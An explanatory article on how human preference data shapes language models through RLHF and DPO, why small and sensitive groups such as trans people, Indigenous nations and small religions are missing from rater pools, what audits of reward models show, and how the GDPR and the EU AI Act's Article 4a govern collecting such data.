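# Learning the preferences of small populations whose data is protected

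## How do human preferences get into an AI model, and why do small groups drop out?

Preference learning is the part of AI development in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later answers. It matters most for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A developer first trains such a model to predict text, much of it from the web. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it has no settled way of responding to requests until the next stage, called post-training. In much of post-training, developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. A rater is anyone who judges answers this way, including paid workers, volunteers, and ordinary users whom a chat service asks to pick between two replies.

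Few raters come from small groups such as people with a rare illness, trans people, members of an Indigenous nation or followers of a small religion, even though they use the same models as everyone else. Many of them have good reason not to disclose that they belong to such a group, so a developer who wants to learn their preferences has to find them without revealing who they are.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody has managed to write down what people want as a formula. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in the chapter *Preference Data*.

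### One comparison, from rater to model

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an old model but a convenient example, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes every step of its training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. To produce the starting model, OpenAI fine-tuned its existing model GPT-3 on these answers, meaning it continued GPT-3's training on this much smaller set. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, often one that a customer had typed. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair is one preference comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the one the rater preferred. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

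To turn such records into something a computer can optimise, developers commonly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, the reward, and ties the rater's choice to the gap between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

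Here $r(x,A)$ is the reward of response $A$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance.

Nobody can observe the rewards, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to supply them. It usually begins as a copy of the starting model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, with $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, the training computes a loss:

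$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

The formula has no term for the rater, so each response gets one reward, as if everybody judged on the same scale, and whatever makes one person choose differently from another counts as chance. The slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describe preferences as having many dimensions, which the method leaves "squashed into one number". InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on the winner only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared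 with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. That small drop is good evidence that the reward model had not merely memorised a few individuals' tastes. But all five groups came from the same 40 or so people, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts the choices of people whom that kind of recruitment never reaches.

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the language model itself. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that its scores rise. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

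$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model. The first part is the average reward. The second part penalises drift from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those the raters saw. Without the penalty, training can also push the model towards repeating a handful of high-scoring answers everywhere. On subjects that no rater covered, the model's behaviour therefore depends on the starting model's tendencies and on whatever the reward model extrapolates from other people's choices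 on other subjects.

There is a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, in other words, takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it up or down according to the reward. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7; with $\beta = 0.5$, by about 7.4. The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by turning the equation round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

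$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of each reward is a score $s$ that the developer can read off the language model itself, by comparing its probability for an answer with the starting model's:

$$s(y) = \beta \big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

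The loss then has the same form as the reward model's, with this score in place of the reward, and the developer can apply it to the language model directly:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. In tests on summarization, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF without needing a separate reward model. Switching from RLHF to DPO changes little for a small group, because both methods use the same comparisons and assume one reward for everyone.

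### Red-teaming and written principles

Comparisons about harm often come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can fix the faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for the AI company Anthropic. After each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. These choices were used to train a reward model to prefer the less harmful reply. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the workers' own sense of harm became the standard. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. A harm that only members of a small group would recognise, such as a reply that would reveal a trans user's history to an employer, gets into such data only if one of the attackers happens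 to think of it.

Written principles can guide the choice between a model's answers. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers using a short list of principles, called the constitution. Further training on the rewritten answers produces a new starting model, which then writes pairs of answers to red-team prompts. A language model picks the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. These comparisons replaced the human ones about harm, while human raters still supplied those about helpfulness, and the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. The constitution had only around ten principles. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen them in a "fairly ad hoc" way and wanted a wider set of people to redo them.

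The approach has since grown. Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 at several stages of training, and its model Claude uses it to rank possible responses for training later versions. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind today's leading models comes from people and how much from other models. Lambert also found no open model, as of 2026, whose makers had released all of its human preference data together with the collection methods.

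A written rule could in principle help a small group a good deal, since one sentence can protect a thousand people as easily as a hundred million, but someone has to know that the rule is needed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that such methods move decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards central authorities, namely the model that does the judging and whoever instructs it. A group with no members among the raters may also have none among the people who write the rules.

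### What makes a population small, and membership sensitive

A small population here is a group so small that an ordinary panel of raters includes few or none of its members. Whether a group counts as small therefore depends on the panel. For example, a group that makes up 0.1% of adults would have 50,000 members in a country with 50 million adults, yet it could still be missing from a dataset that took months to collect.

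Many small populations pose no difficulty beyond their size. Most owners of vintage tractors, for example, would willingly identify themselves on a form. Membership becomes sensitive when people who disclose it can lose a job, an insurance policy, their family's acceptance or their physical safety. European law gives special protection to several such traits, including health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

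Members of a small group are also easier to identify. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a user who asks about changing medication and mentions being 35, a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, and two years into early-onset Parkinson's disease. A filter that looks for names and addresses would pass this prompt, but the combination of details might well identify the user. As a rough illustration, a city with a million adults has about 1,000 members of the 0.1% group. If a tenth of them are in their early thirties and one in fifty of those writes software, only about two people fit the description. At the same rates, about 2,000 members of the majority would match on age and occupation.

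### Never asked, not recorded, or merged

The simplest way for a group to drop out is for nobody to ask its members. If a developer draws $n$ raters at random from the adult population, the chance that none belongs to the 0.1% group is $0.999^n$.

| Raters drawn at random | Members expected | Chance of no member at all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero |

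A pool of 40 raters, about the size of InstructGPT's, will almost certainly miss the group. A representative panel of 1,500 will probably include a member, but one or two people are too few to show what the group prefers or how much its members differ. Even with 100 members, an estimate of the share who prefer one response to another would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the developer would have to recruit 100,000 raters to expect that many.

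Lambert explains that developers keep buying new batches of comparisons as their models change, because comparisons work best when the answers in them come from the model in training or a closely related one. A developer who did find 100 members would therefore want to ask them again for the next model. These figures also assume a random draw from all adults, and real rater pools are far from random.

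In other cases, members of a small group take part without anyone knowing that they belong to it. A chat service with 50 million users would have about 50,000 from the 0.1% group if they used it as often as other people do, and some of them will have clicked on the better of two replies. Their choices may well be in the training data, but without a record of who belongs to the group, no one can check whether the finished model serves them worse. Anthropic's red-teaming project had the same problem on a smaller scale. Ganguli and colleagues asked their workers to fill in a demographic survey, and 115 of the 324 did so. The survey was anonymous, which protected the workers but prevented the researchers from examining whether people from different backgrounds had attacked the model differently. Having several people rate each comparison would at least expose disagreement, but OpenAI used only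 one rater for most comparisons to save money. When that rater belonged to a small group and chose differently from the majority, the choice looked the same as a mistake.

The remaining possibility is that the dataset records membership, but under a category too broad to be useful. The survey of red-teamers had a row for "American Indian or Alaska Native", with two people in it. That row covers hundreds of separate nations with their own languages, laws and religious restrictions on what outsiders may know. A form that lists a few kinds of disability and then "Other" similarly fails to identify people with a rare disease. Merging groups can hide even a strong preference. Suppose 100 members of the 0.1% group share a category with 1,900 other people, and 90% of the members prefer the first of two responses while only 30% of the others do. Only 33% of the whole category prefers the first response,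 so anyone relying on that figure would wrongly conclude that the members prefer the second.

What a developer can do depends on which of these has happened. Recruiting more raters helps if nobody has asked the group, but not if members' answers are already in the data without a label. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority, the judgements of raters from that minority should perhaps count for more. The developer would need to know which raters belong to the minority to apply that weight. With a merged category, as in the example above, the extra weight would go to 19 outsiders for every member. Targeted recruitment would avoid the need for 100,000 raters, but it also starts by asking people whether they belong to the group, which many members have reason to keep private.

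## Who is missing from the data used to align models?

Developers publish little about the people whose judgements shape their models, and several of the best-known descriptions date from 2022. OpenAI surveyed the roughly 40 contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT, and 19 replied. Of these, more than four in ten came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, nobody was over 64, and all but two had a university degree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares these figures with those for other early pools of raters, four of which appear here.

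| Pool (2022) | People who described themselves | Where they came from | White | Non-binary | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters | 19 of about 40 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, others | 32% | 1 person | none |
| Anthropic's main chat raters | 28 | US | 68% | none | none |
| Raters for a British dialogue project | 533 | UK | 81% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Anthropic's red-teamers | 115 of 324 | US | 82% | 1 person | 1 person |

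Twenty-eight chat raters supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an early Anthropic assistant. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) also includes the British figures, and its raters all had English as their first language.

A "none" in the table doesn't prove that nobody from the group took part. These percentages cover only the people who answered, and many didn't. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), crowdworkers marked and rewrote demographic terms in texts, and those who declined to state their gender did 46% of the work. Earlier surveys of the same online workforce had often left out non-binary and Native American people. When this project included them, 0.7% of respondents identified as non-binary and 2.1% as Native American.

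### What developers disclose now

Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and some of the reasons are commercial. Developers buy comparisons from data vendors in weekly batches, and a contract worth about $500,000 counts as small. The vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. Many newcomers avoid the expense by using judgements from other AI models. The large companies still pay people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all hiring human specialists in 2025. Lambert considers it an open question who these professional raters are and how their workplace affects their choices. Even a varied workforce may have limited influence because, as Ziems and colleagues note, clients and project managers often decide which values the raters should apply.

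Open datasets give a better view of who the raters are. Lambert counts NVIDIA's HelpSteer series among the largest recent releases of human preferences. The original *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 raters in the United States. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 from 77 countries and regions, who judged 40,476 pairs of responses in 13 natural languages and 14 programming languages. Much of the work required a relevant degree, experience as a software engineer or fluency in a particular language.

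The dataset's quality checks can still remove a small group's view after a member has given it. Three to five people rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most, and drop the item if those three differ by more than two points. Suppose four raters choose 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the fifth, a trans woman, chooses −3 because the second response would reveal her history to an employer. Her rating is dropped and the item enters the dataset as a 2. If only she and two of the others had rated the pair, the whole item would have been dropped. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, and little may be lost when the questions are about code, but on questions of harm it treats an informed objection as an error. Wang and colleagues also removed items with biased or stereotyped responses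 before rating began, so the raters could not say which of those responses they found demeaning.

Meta took a different approach with Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement instead of discarding it. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. *PLURAL* (2026), another multi-country dataset, has about 18,000 records each for India and Brazil, fewer than Community Alignment has for either country.

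These datasets have broadened the pool of raters mostly by country and language, which does little to include people who are a tiny minority everywhere. Even if raters were drawn at random, Community Alignment would include about four members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, and HelpSteer3-Preference would include about six, who might each live in a different country.

### PRISM's smallest groups

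PRISM is smaller, but it links each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 adults in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each filled in a survey about themselves and how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", with no guidelines about what counts as good. 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. About 99% of the text is in English.

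Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom, matching each sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere to stop countries with many Prolific workers from dominating. The combined sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and its smallest groups are very small. The last two columns of the table come from a later tally in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

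| Group in PRISM | Completed the survey | Also rated conversations | Prompts with rated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary or third gender | 21 | 20 | 448 |
| Middle Eastern or Arab | 14 | 12 | 280 |
| Indigenous or First Peoples | 8 | 8 | 148 |
| Muslim | 31 | 29 | 591 |
| Buddhist | 12 | 10 | 165 |
| Folk religion | 6 | 6 | 143 |
| Hindu | 5 | 5 | 98 |
| Sikh | 4 | 3 | 52 |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 1,396 | 27,172 |

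There are more than a billion Hindus in the world, but only five in PRISM. Another 59 participants preferred not to state their religion, more than all the Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs combined. The regional labels can also be misleading, since 47 of the 50 participants born in the Middle East were born in Israel. Only nine participants were born in India and one in Brazil, and *PLURAL* rejects PRISM as a basis for training country-specific versions of a model because its samples are too small.

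Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. Kirk and colleagues sorted these into the groups above. Some of their analyses needed larger groups, so they combined them further. The resulting "Other" ethnicity puts Indigenous people together with Middle Eastern and Arab people, and they concede that such a category has little real-world meaning. Anyone who downloads the data can separate the two groups again, but they contain only eight and 14 people, whose detailed profiles also make them easier to re-identify.

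Kirk and colleagues found that even 100 randomly chosen participants were too few for a stable ranking of the models. When they repeatedly drew samples of that size, first place was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models.

Leaving people out of the data also leaves out the questions they would have asked. Women and non-binary participants, for instance, were more likely than men to ask the models about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, so a panel without them would yield fewer comparisons on those subjects.

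### Does it matter who is on the panel?

Kirk and colleagues tested this in an experiment on welfare, meaning how well a model suits the people who have to use it. They drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample and, for each panel, picked whichever of 21 existing models it rated highest on average. Ideally they would have trained a separate model on each panel's feedback, but that was beyond the scope of the project. They then looked up the chosen model's ratings from the whole US sample and, separately, from its non-white, non-male and younger members. Further panels consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

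Larger panels tended to pick better models for the population, and all-male panels did worse than mixed panels of the same size. Judged by the average rating across the whole population, all-white panels did slightly better than representative panels and were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction, but the models they picked left non-white people worse off.

Leaving a minority out of the panel that chooses a model can raise the whole population's average rating of the chosen model, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80% of people rate model A at 70 and model B at 66, while the other 20% rate A at 50 and B at 62. Model A has the higher average, 66 against 65.2. A panel drawn only from the majority always picks A. A representative panel usually does too, but sometimes it includes enough minority members to pick B. Choosing B lowers the population's average by 0.8 points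 and raises the minority's rating by 12. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the all-majority panel was better. If the minority were only 0.1% of the population, even a representative panel of 100 would almost never include enough of its members to change the choice.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the experiment. The US sample had about 230 people after rebalancing, and the "non-white" category combines groups that may want different things. Participants also chose their own topics, so a panel may have favoured a model because it was good at the topics its members chose. But the UK sample gave similar results, and so did a second measure based on which model people chose. By that measure, no model satisfied a majority of Americans, and the most popular one won 45% of the time when it appeared beside others.

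### Auditing reward models by group

Li and colleagues moved the test from chat models to reward models. They took nine openly available ones, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and ran them on PRISM's prompts and answers. They split each participant's ratings into pairs and checked whether the reward model ranked each pair the same way as the participant. A group's agreement rate $\alpha(s)$ is the share of its pairs on which the two match. The disparity for a trait such as religion is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates:

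$$\Delta = \max_{s,t} |\alpha(s) - \alpha(t)|$$

| Trait | Disparity across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a statistically significant difference (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The audit also covered age, employment, education and marital status. Its results are good evidence that reward models fit some broad groups better than others, but much weaker evidence about any one small group. The disparity depends on the two most extreme groups, and a group with few members can land at an extreme by chance. PRISM's three Sikh raters, for example, supply roughly 140 pairs. If a reward model's true agreement rate with them were 60%, the measured rate could easily be eight points too high or too low, even if every pair were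 independent. The pairs are not independent, because they come from only three people. The gaps for English proficiency reach 11 points, but fewer than half of them are statistically significant, and the smallest group has five people. Chance probably also explains some of the large gap for religion.

To get around the shortage of people, Li and colleagues ran a second test with simulated answers. They prompted language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had a reward model score the answers. Answers written as non-binary people averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for women and −5.57 for men. Among the ethnic groups, Indigenous answers scored lowest, at −6.33, and white answers highest, at −5.47. Non-religious answers scored higher than those of every religion. No member of any group wrote or checked the answers, so the scores may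 reflect how GPT-4o portrays an Indigenous person as much as how the reward model treats one.

Li and colleagues also checked the geographical pattern on CIVICS, a collection of real statements from public institutions. Scores again differed by country, but the order changed. Canadian statements ranked sixth of seven countries, whereas answers written in the name of North Americans outside the US had earlier been among the highest-scoring. This supports the finding that reward models respond to regional differences in text, but casts doubt on any fixed ranking of whom they favour.

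Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the disparity by training two reward models further to give equal scores to answers written for different groups. This cut the average disparity from 5.9 points to 3.4 in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. But both models became worse at ordinary judgements, and their scores on a standard test of chat answers fell from 94.4 to 88.8 and from 91.6 to 81.8. Equal scores are also an imperfect goal, because a reward model could achieve them by giving every answer the same score, without learning anyone's preferences. The method also needs answers labelled by group, which Li and colleagues accept may be impossible to get where privacy is a concern.

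### Is absence from the data the cause?

Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of raters explains the gaps, but they didn't test this explanation. The reward models differ in their training data, size and design, and nobody recorded which groups most of the original raters belonged to.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a causal test, though they varied the answers on offer. Through the polling company YouGov, they asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday prompts, written to express different values. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed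 traditional values only 15% of the time. A religious rater choosing among those four would often find none that reflected her faith.

To see whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and produced several sets of candidate answers. A language model rated them, always preferring the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates hardly moved towards that value, beating the original model about half the time, no better than chance. This was true even when the candidates came from all 21 models in PRISM. The researchers then prompted a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on those candidates beat the original around 70–90% of the time.

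The difference must come from the candidate answers, since the prompts, the simulated rater and the training methods stayed the same. A preference that no answer expresses can't be learned from comparisons, however many raters hold it. A small population therefore needs answers that express its preferences as well as members to rate them. A general request for diverse values was enough to produce religious answers, which are common on the web, but the experiment doesn't show that it would produce an answer that respects one Indigenous nation's rules about sacred knowledge.

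There is fair evidence that the choice of panel affects which model people get, and strong evidence that gaps in the answers carry over into the model. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train one model with a small group's raters and another without them, then ask the group's members which serves them better.

### Groups that no panel describes

PRISM has no figures at all for some small populations. Its survey covered age, gender, work, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but had no question about illness, disability, sexual orientation or being trans. The data can't distinguish a trans man who ticked "male" from other men, or a participant with a rare disease from a healthy one. The British project and both Anthropic pools did include a question about sexual orientation, so PRISM has less information on that point despite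 being later and larger. Anyone under 18 is absent from PRISM by design, as is almost everyone who doesn't speak English or work online.

Asking more questions would fill some of these gaps, but describing a small panel can expose its members. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had nine annotators, three per country. The researchers reported the annotators' backgrounds only by country team because individual descriptions could have identified them. One annotator chose not to fill in the background questionnaire, and the researchers supplied that person's characteristics from their own knowledge.

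## What does data protection law forbid, and what does it allow?

If *GENDIS* had been produced in the European Union, it could not normally have filled in a colleague's ethnicity or religion after that person chose not to state it. It could have recorded the same facts about any annotator who agreed. European law makes it hard to label people without asking them, but it lets developers ask, so it can explain only part of why small groups are missing from preference data.

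The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It binds organisations based in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or track what they do there. It generally doesn't cover an American company that pays Americans to rate answers in the United States. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A record of which response a rater preferred is personal data as long as the developer can trace it to the rater, even if a code has replaced the name.

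### Article 9 and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special category data. This means data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing covers almost anything done with data, from collecting it to deleting it. Belonging to the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, counts as ethnic origin, being Sikh counts as religion, and having a rare disease counts as health. Gender identity is not on the list, but a record that someone is trans will often reveal medical treatment, so a careful developer would treat it as covered. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) points out that age and gender are not on the list either, although EU law forbids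 discrimination on both grounds.

The ban has ten exceptions, and the most useful one here is explicit consent. A developer can ask people about their religion or illness, explain what will happen to the answer, and record it if they expressly agree. They must be free to refuse. PRISM asked its participants about ethnicity and religion and let them decline, and the British dialogue project described earlier asked its raters about sexual orientation, both without needing a special law.

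Van Bekkum argues, however, that organisations often can't obtain valid consent because they hold too much power over the person they are asking. A full-time rater may not feel free to leave a form about illness blank when their manager hands it round, whereas someone who takes part in occasional paid studies can skip one that asks about illness. Each person also has to consent individually, so a chat service can't use consent to find out which of its millions of users belong to a small group unless they answer. People can also withdraw consent later, which is hard to handle once a model has been trained on their answers.

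Researchers have their own exception, but it applies only through an EU or national law that sets safeguards. German law, for example, allows scientific research on special category data without consent if the research needs the data and the interest in doing it substantially outweighs the person's interest in preventing it. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as research, so a company could plausibly use this exception to study how a reward model treats a minority. Training a commercial chatbot would be harder to defend as research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research that might have clarified the matter, but an early compromise among the member states removed it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

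The exception for "substantial public interest" also depends on a separate law. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that used it to let developers correct bias in AI. The EU has since filled this gap with the AI Act.

Article 9 allows a non-profit association with a religious aim to process data about its own members without explicit consent, provided that it does not disclose the data to outsiders. A small church could therefore survey its congregation about a chatbot's answers, but it would need members' consent to give a developer records that identify them. Patient organisations have no equivalent exception under Article 9.

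### When does a comparison reveal membership?

Few preference comparisons have a field for the rater's religion or diagnosis, but the prompt may reveal either. In the earlier example, the software engineer's question about Parkinson's medication contains health data about someone others could identify even without a name. A rater code that links a comparison to a demographic survey has the same effect.

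Leaving out a sensitive label is not enough alone to take a dataset outside Article 9, because the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has interpreted the article broadly. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare a partner's name online. Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name, so publishing it counted as processing special category data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate the items when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for someone else.

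A bare choice between two responses is a harder case. In the invented example used earlier, 90% of a 0.1% group preferred the first of two responses, against 30% of everyone else. A rater who picks the first response has only about a 0.3% chance of belonging to the group. But each further question of this kind on which the rater sides with the group triples the odds. After $n$ such choices, and assuming that the questions are independent, the odds are:

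$$\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{not a member})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{n}$$

After seven choices, the probability that a rater belongs to the group is about 69%, and after ten it is 98%. A single choice probably reveals too little to fall under Article 9, but a rater's full history could well reveal enough. The Court has not set a threshold. Whatever the threshold, a developer who runs the calculation to find members without asking them has created the kind of label that Article 9 restricts. Deleting the codes that link a rater's choices would prevent this calculation, but it would also prevent anyone from checking how well the model serves the group.

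### Article 4a of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI products and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. Its original Article 10(5) allowed only the providers of such systems, the companies that develop and market them, to use special category data to find and correct bias. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch dating app whose developer had to correct a bias in its recommendations, according to the country's human rights institute, but had no exception allowing it to collect the sensitive data it needed. General chat assistants mostly fell outside the article too, because they were not classed as high-risk.

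*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this rule with a wider one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article's first paragraph repeats the old permission for high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, and to providers of any other AI system or model, including the large language models behind chat assistants. The preamble describes correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which connects the article to the exception in the GDPR.

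Developers may use the data only to the extent "strictly necessary". The word "strictly" nearly disappeared during the negotiations, but the member states restored the standard, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, a report from a British society for technology lawyers. Van Bekkum explains, from the Court's earlier rulings, that a strictly necessary measure must have a precise aim and be the least intrusive way to achieve it. A developer should therefore decide in advance which bias to look for, use a sample instead of everyone's data if that is enough, and keep the data only briefly, because the risk of a breach grows with time.

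Six further conditions apply, all of them together.

| Condition | Requirement | Meaning for preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can do the job effectively | The developer must rule out simulated raters before using real ones |
| (b) | Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace raters' names, and the records can't freely pass to other projects |
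| (c) | Strict, documented control of access, with duties of confidentiality | Only authorised staff can see which comparisons come from the group |
| (d) | No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Sharing labelled records with vendors or outside auditors is doubtful at best |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The developer can't keep labelled records indefinitely for future models |
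| (f) | A written record of why sensitive data was strictly necessary | The developer must explain why less sensitive data would have failed |

A developer who meets all six still needs one of the general legal grounds the GDPR requires for any use of personal data. Under the old rule, van Bekkum considered legal obligation the most plausible ground, since the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. But Article 4a expressly creates no such obligation for other models. A company that makes a chat assistant would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interest", which means weighing that interest against the rights of the people concerned and giving them a chance to object. Van Bekkum warns that the data may become unrepresentative if too many people object. In a sample of only 100 members, a few dozen objections could be enough to cause this.

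### Does learning a group's preferences count as correcting bias?

Van Bekkum found no definition of bias in the AI Act or its preamble, and the definitions added in 2026 do not include one. But for models that aren't high-risk, Article 4a covers only biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

Measuring how often a reward model agrees with different groups, as Li and colleagues did with PRISM, seems a clear case of bias detection. Retraining a model can count as bias correction. Suppose auditors find that a chat assistant tends to reveal trans users' histories when it drafts letters to their employers. The developer could ask trans raters to compare possible drafts and train the model on their choices. The harm is specific, it concerns the right to privacy, and raters from outside the group had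 missed it.

Failing to satisfy most preferences doesn't violate anyone's rights. If Buddhist raters prefer shorter answers, for example, a model that writes long ones may be a worse product for them. The religious users in the study by Zhang and colleagues are an intermediate case, because models rarely offered them an answer expressing traditional values. That could be seen as a burden on religious freedom or simply as a poor range of choices, and Article 4a gives little help in deciding.

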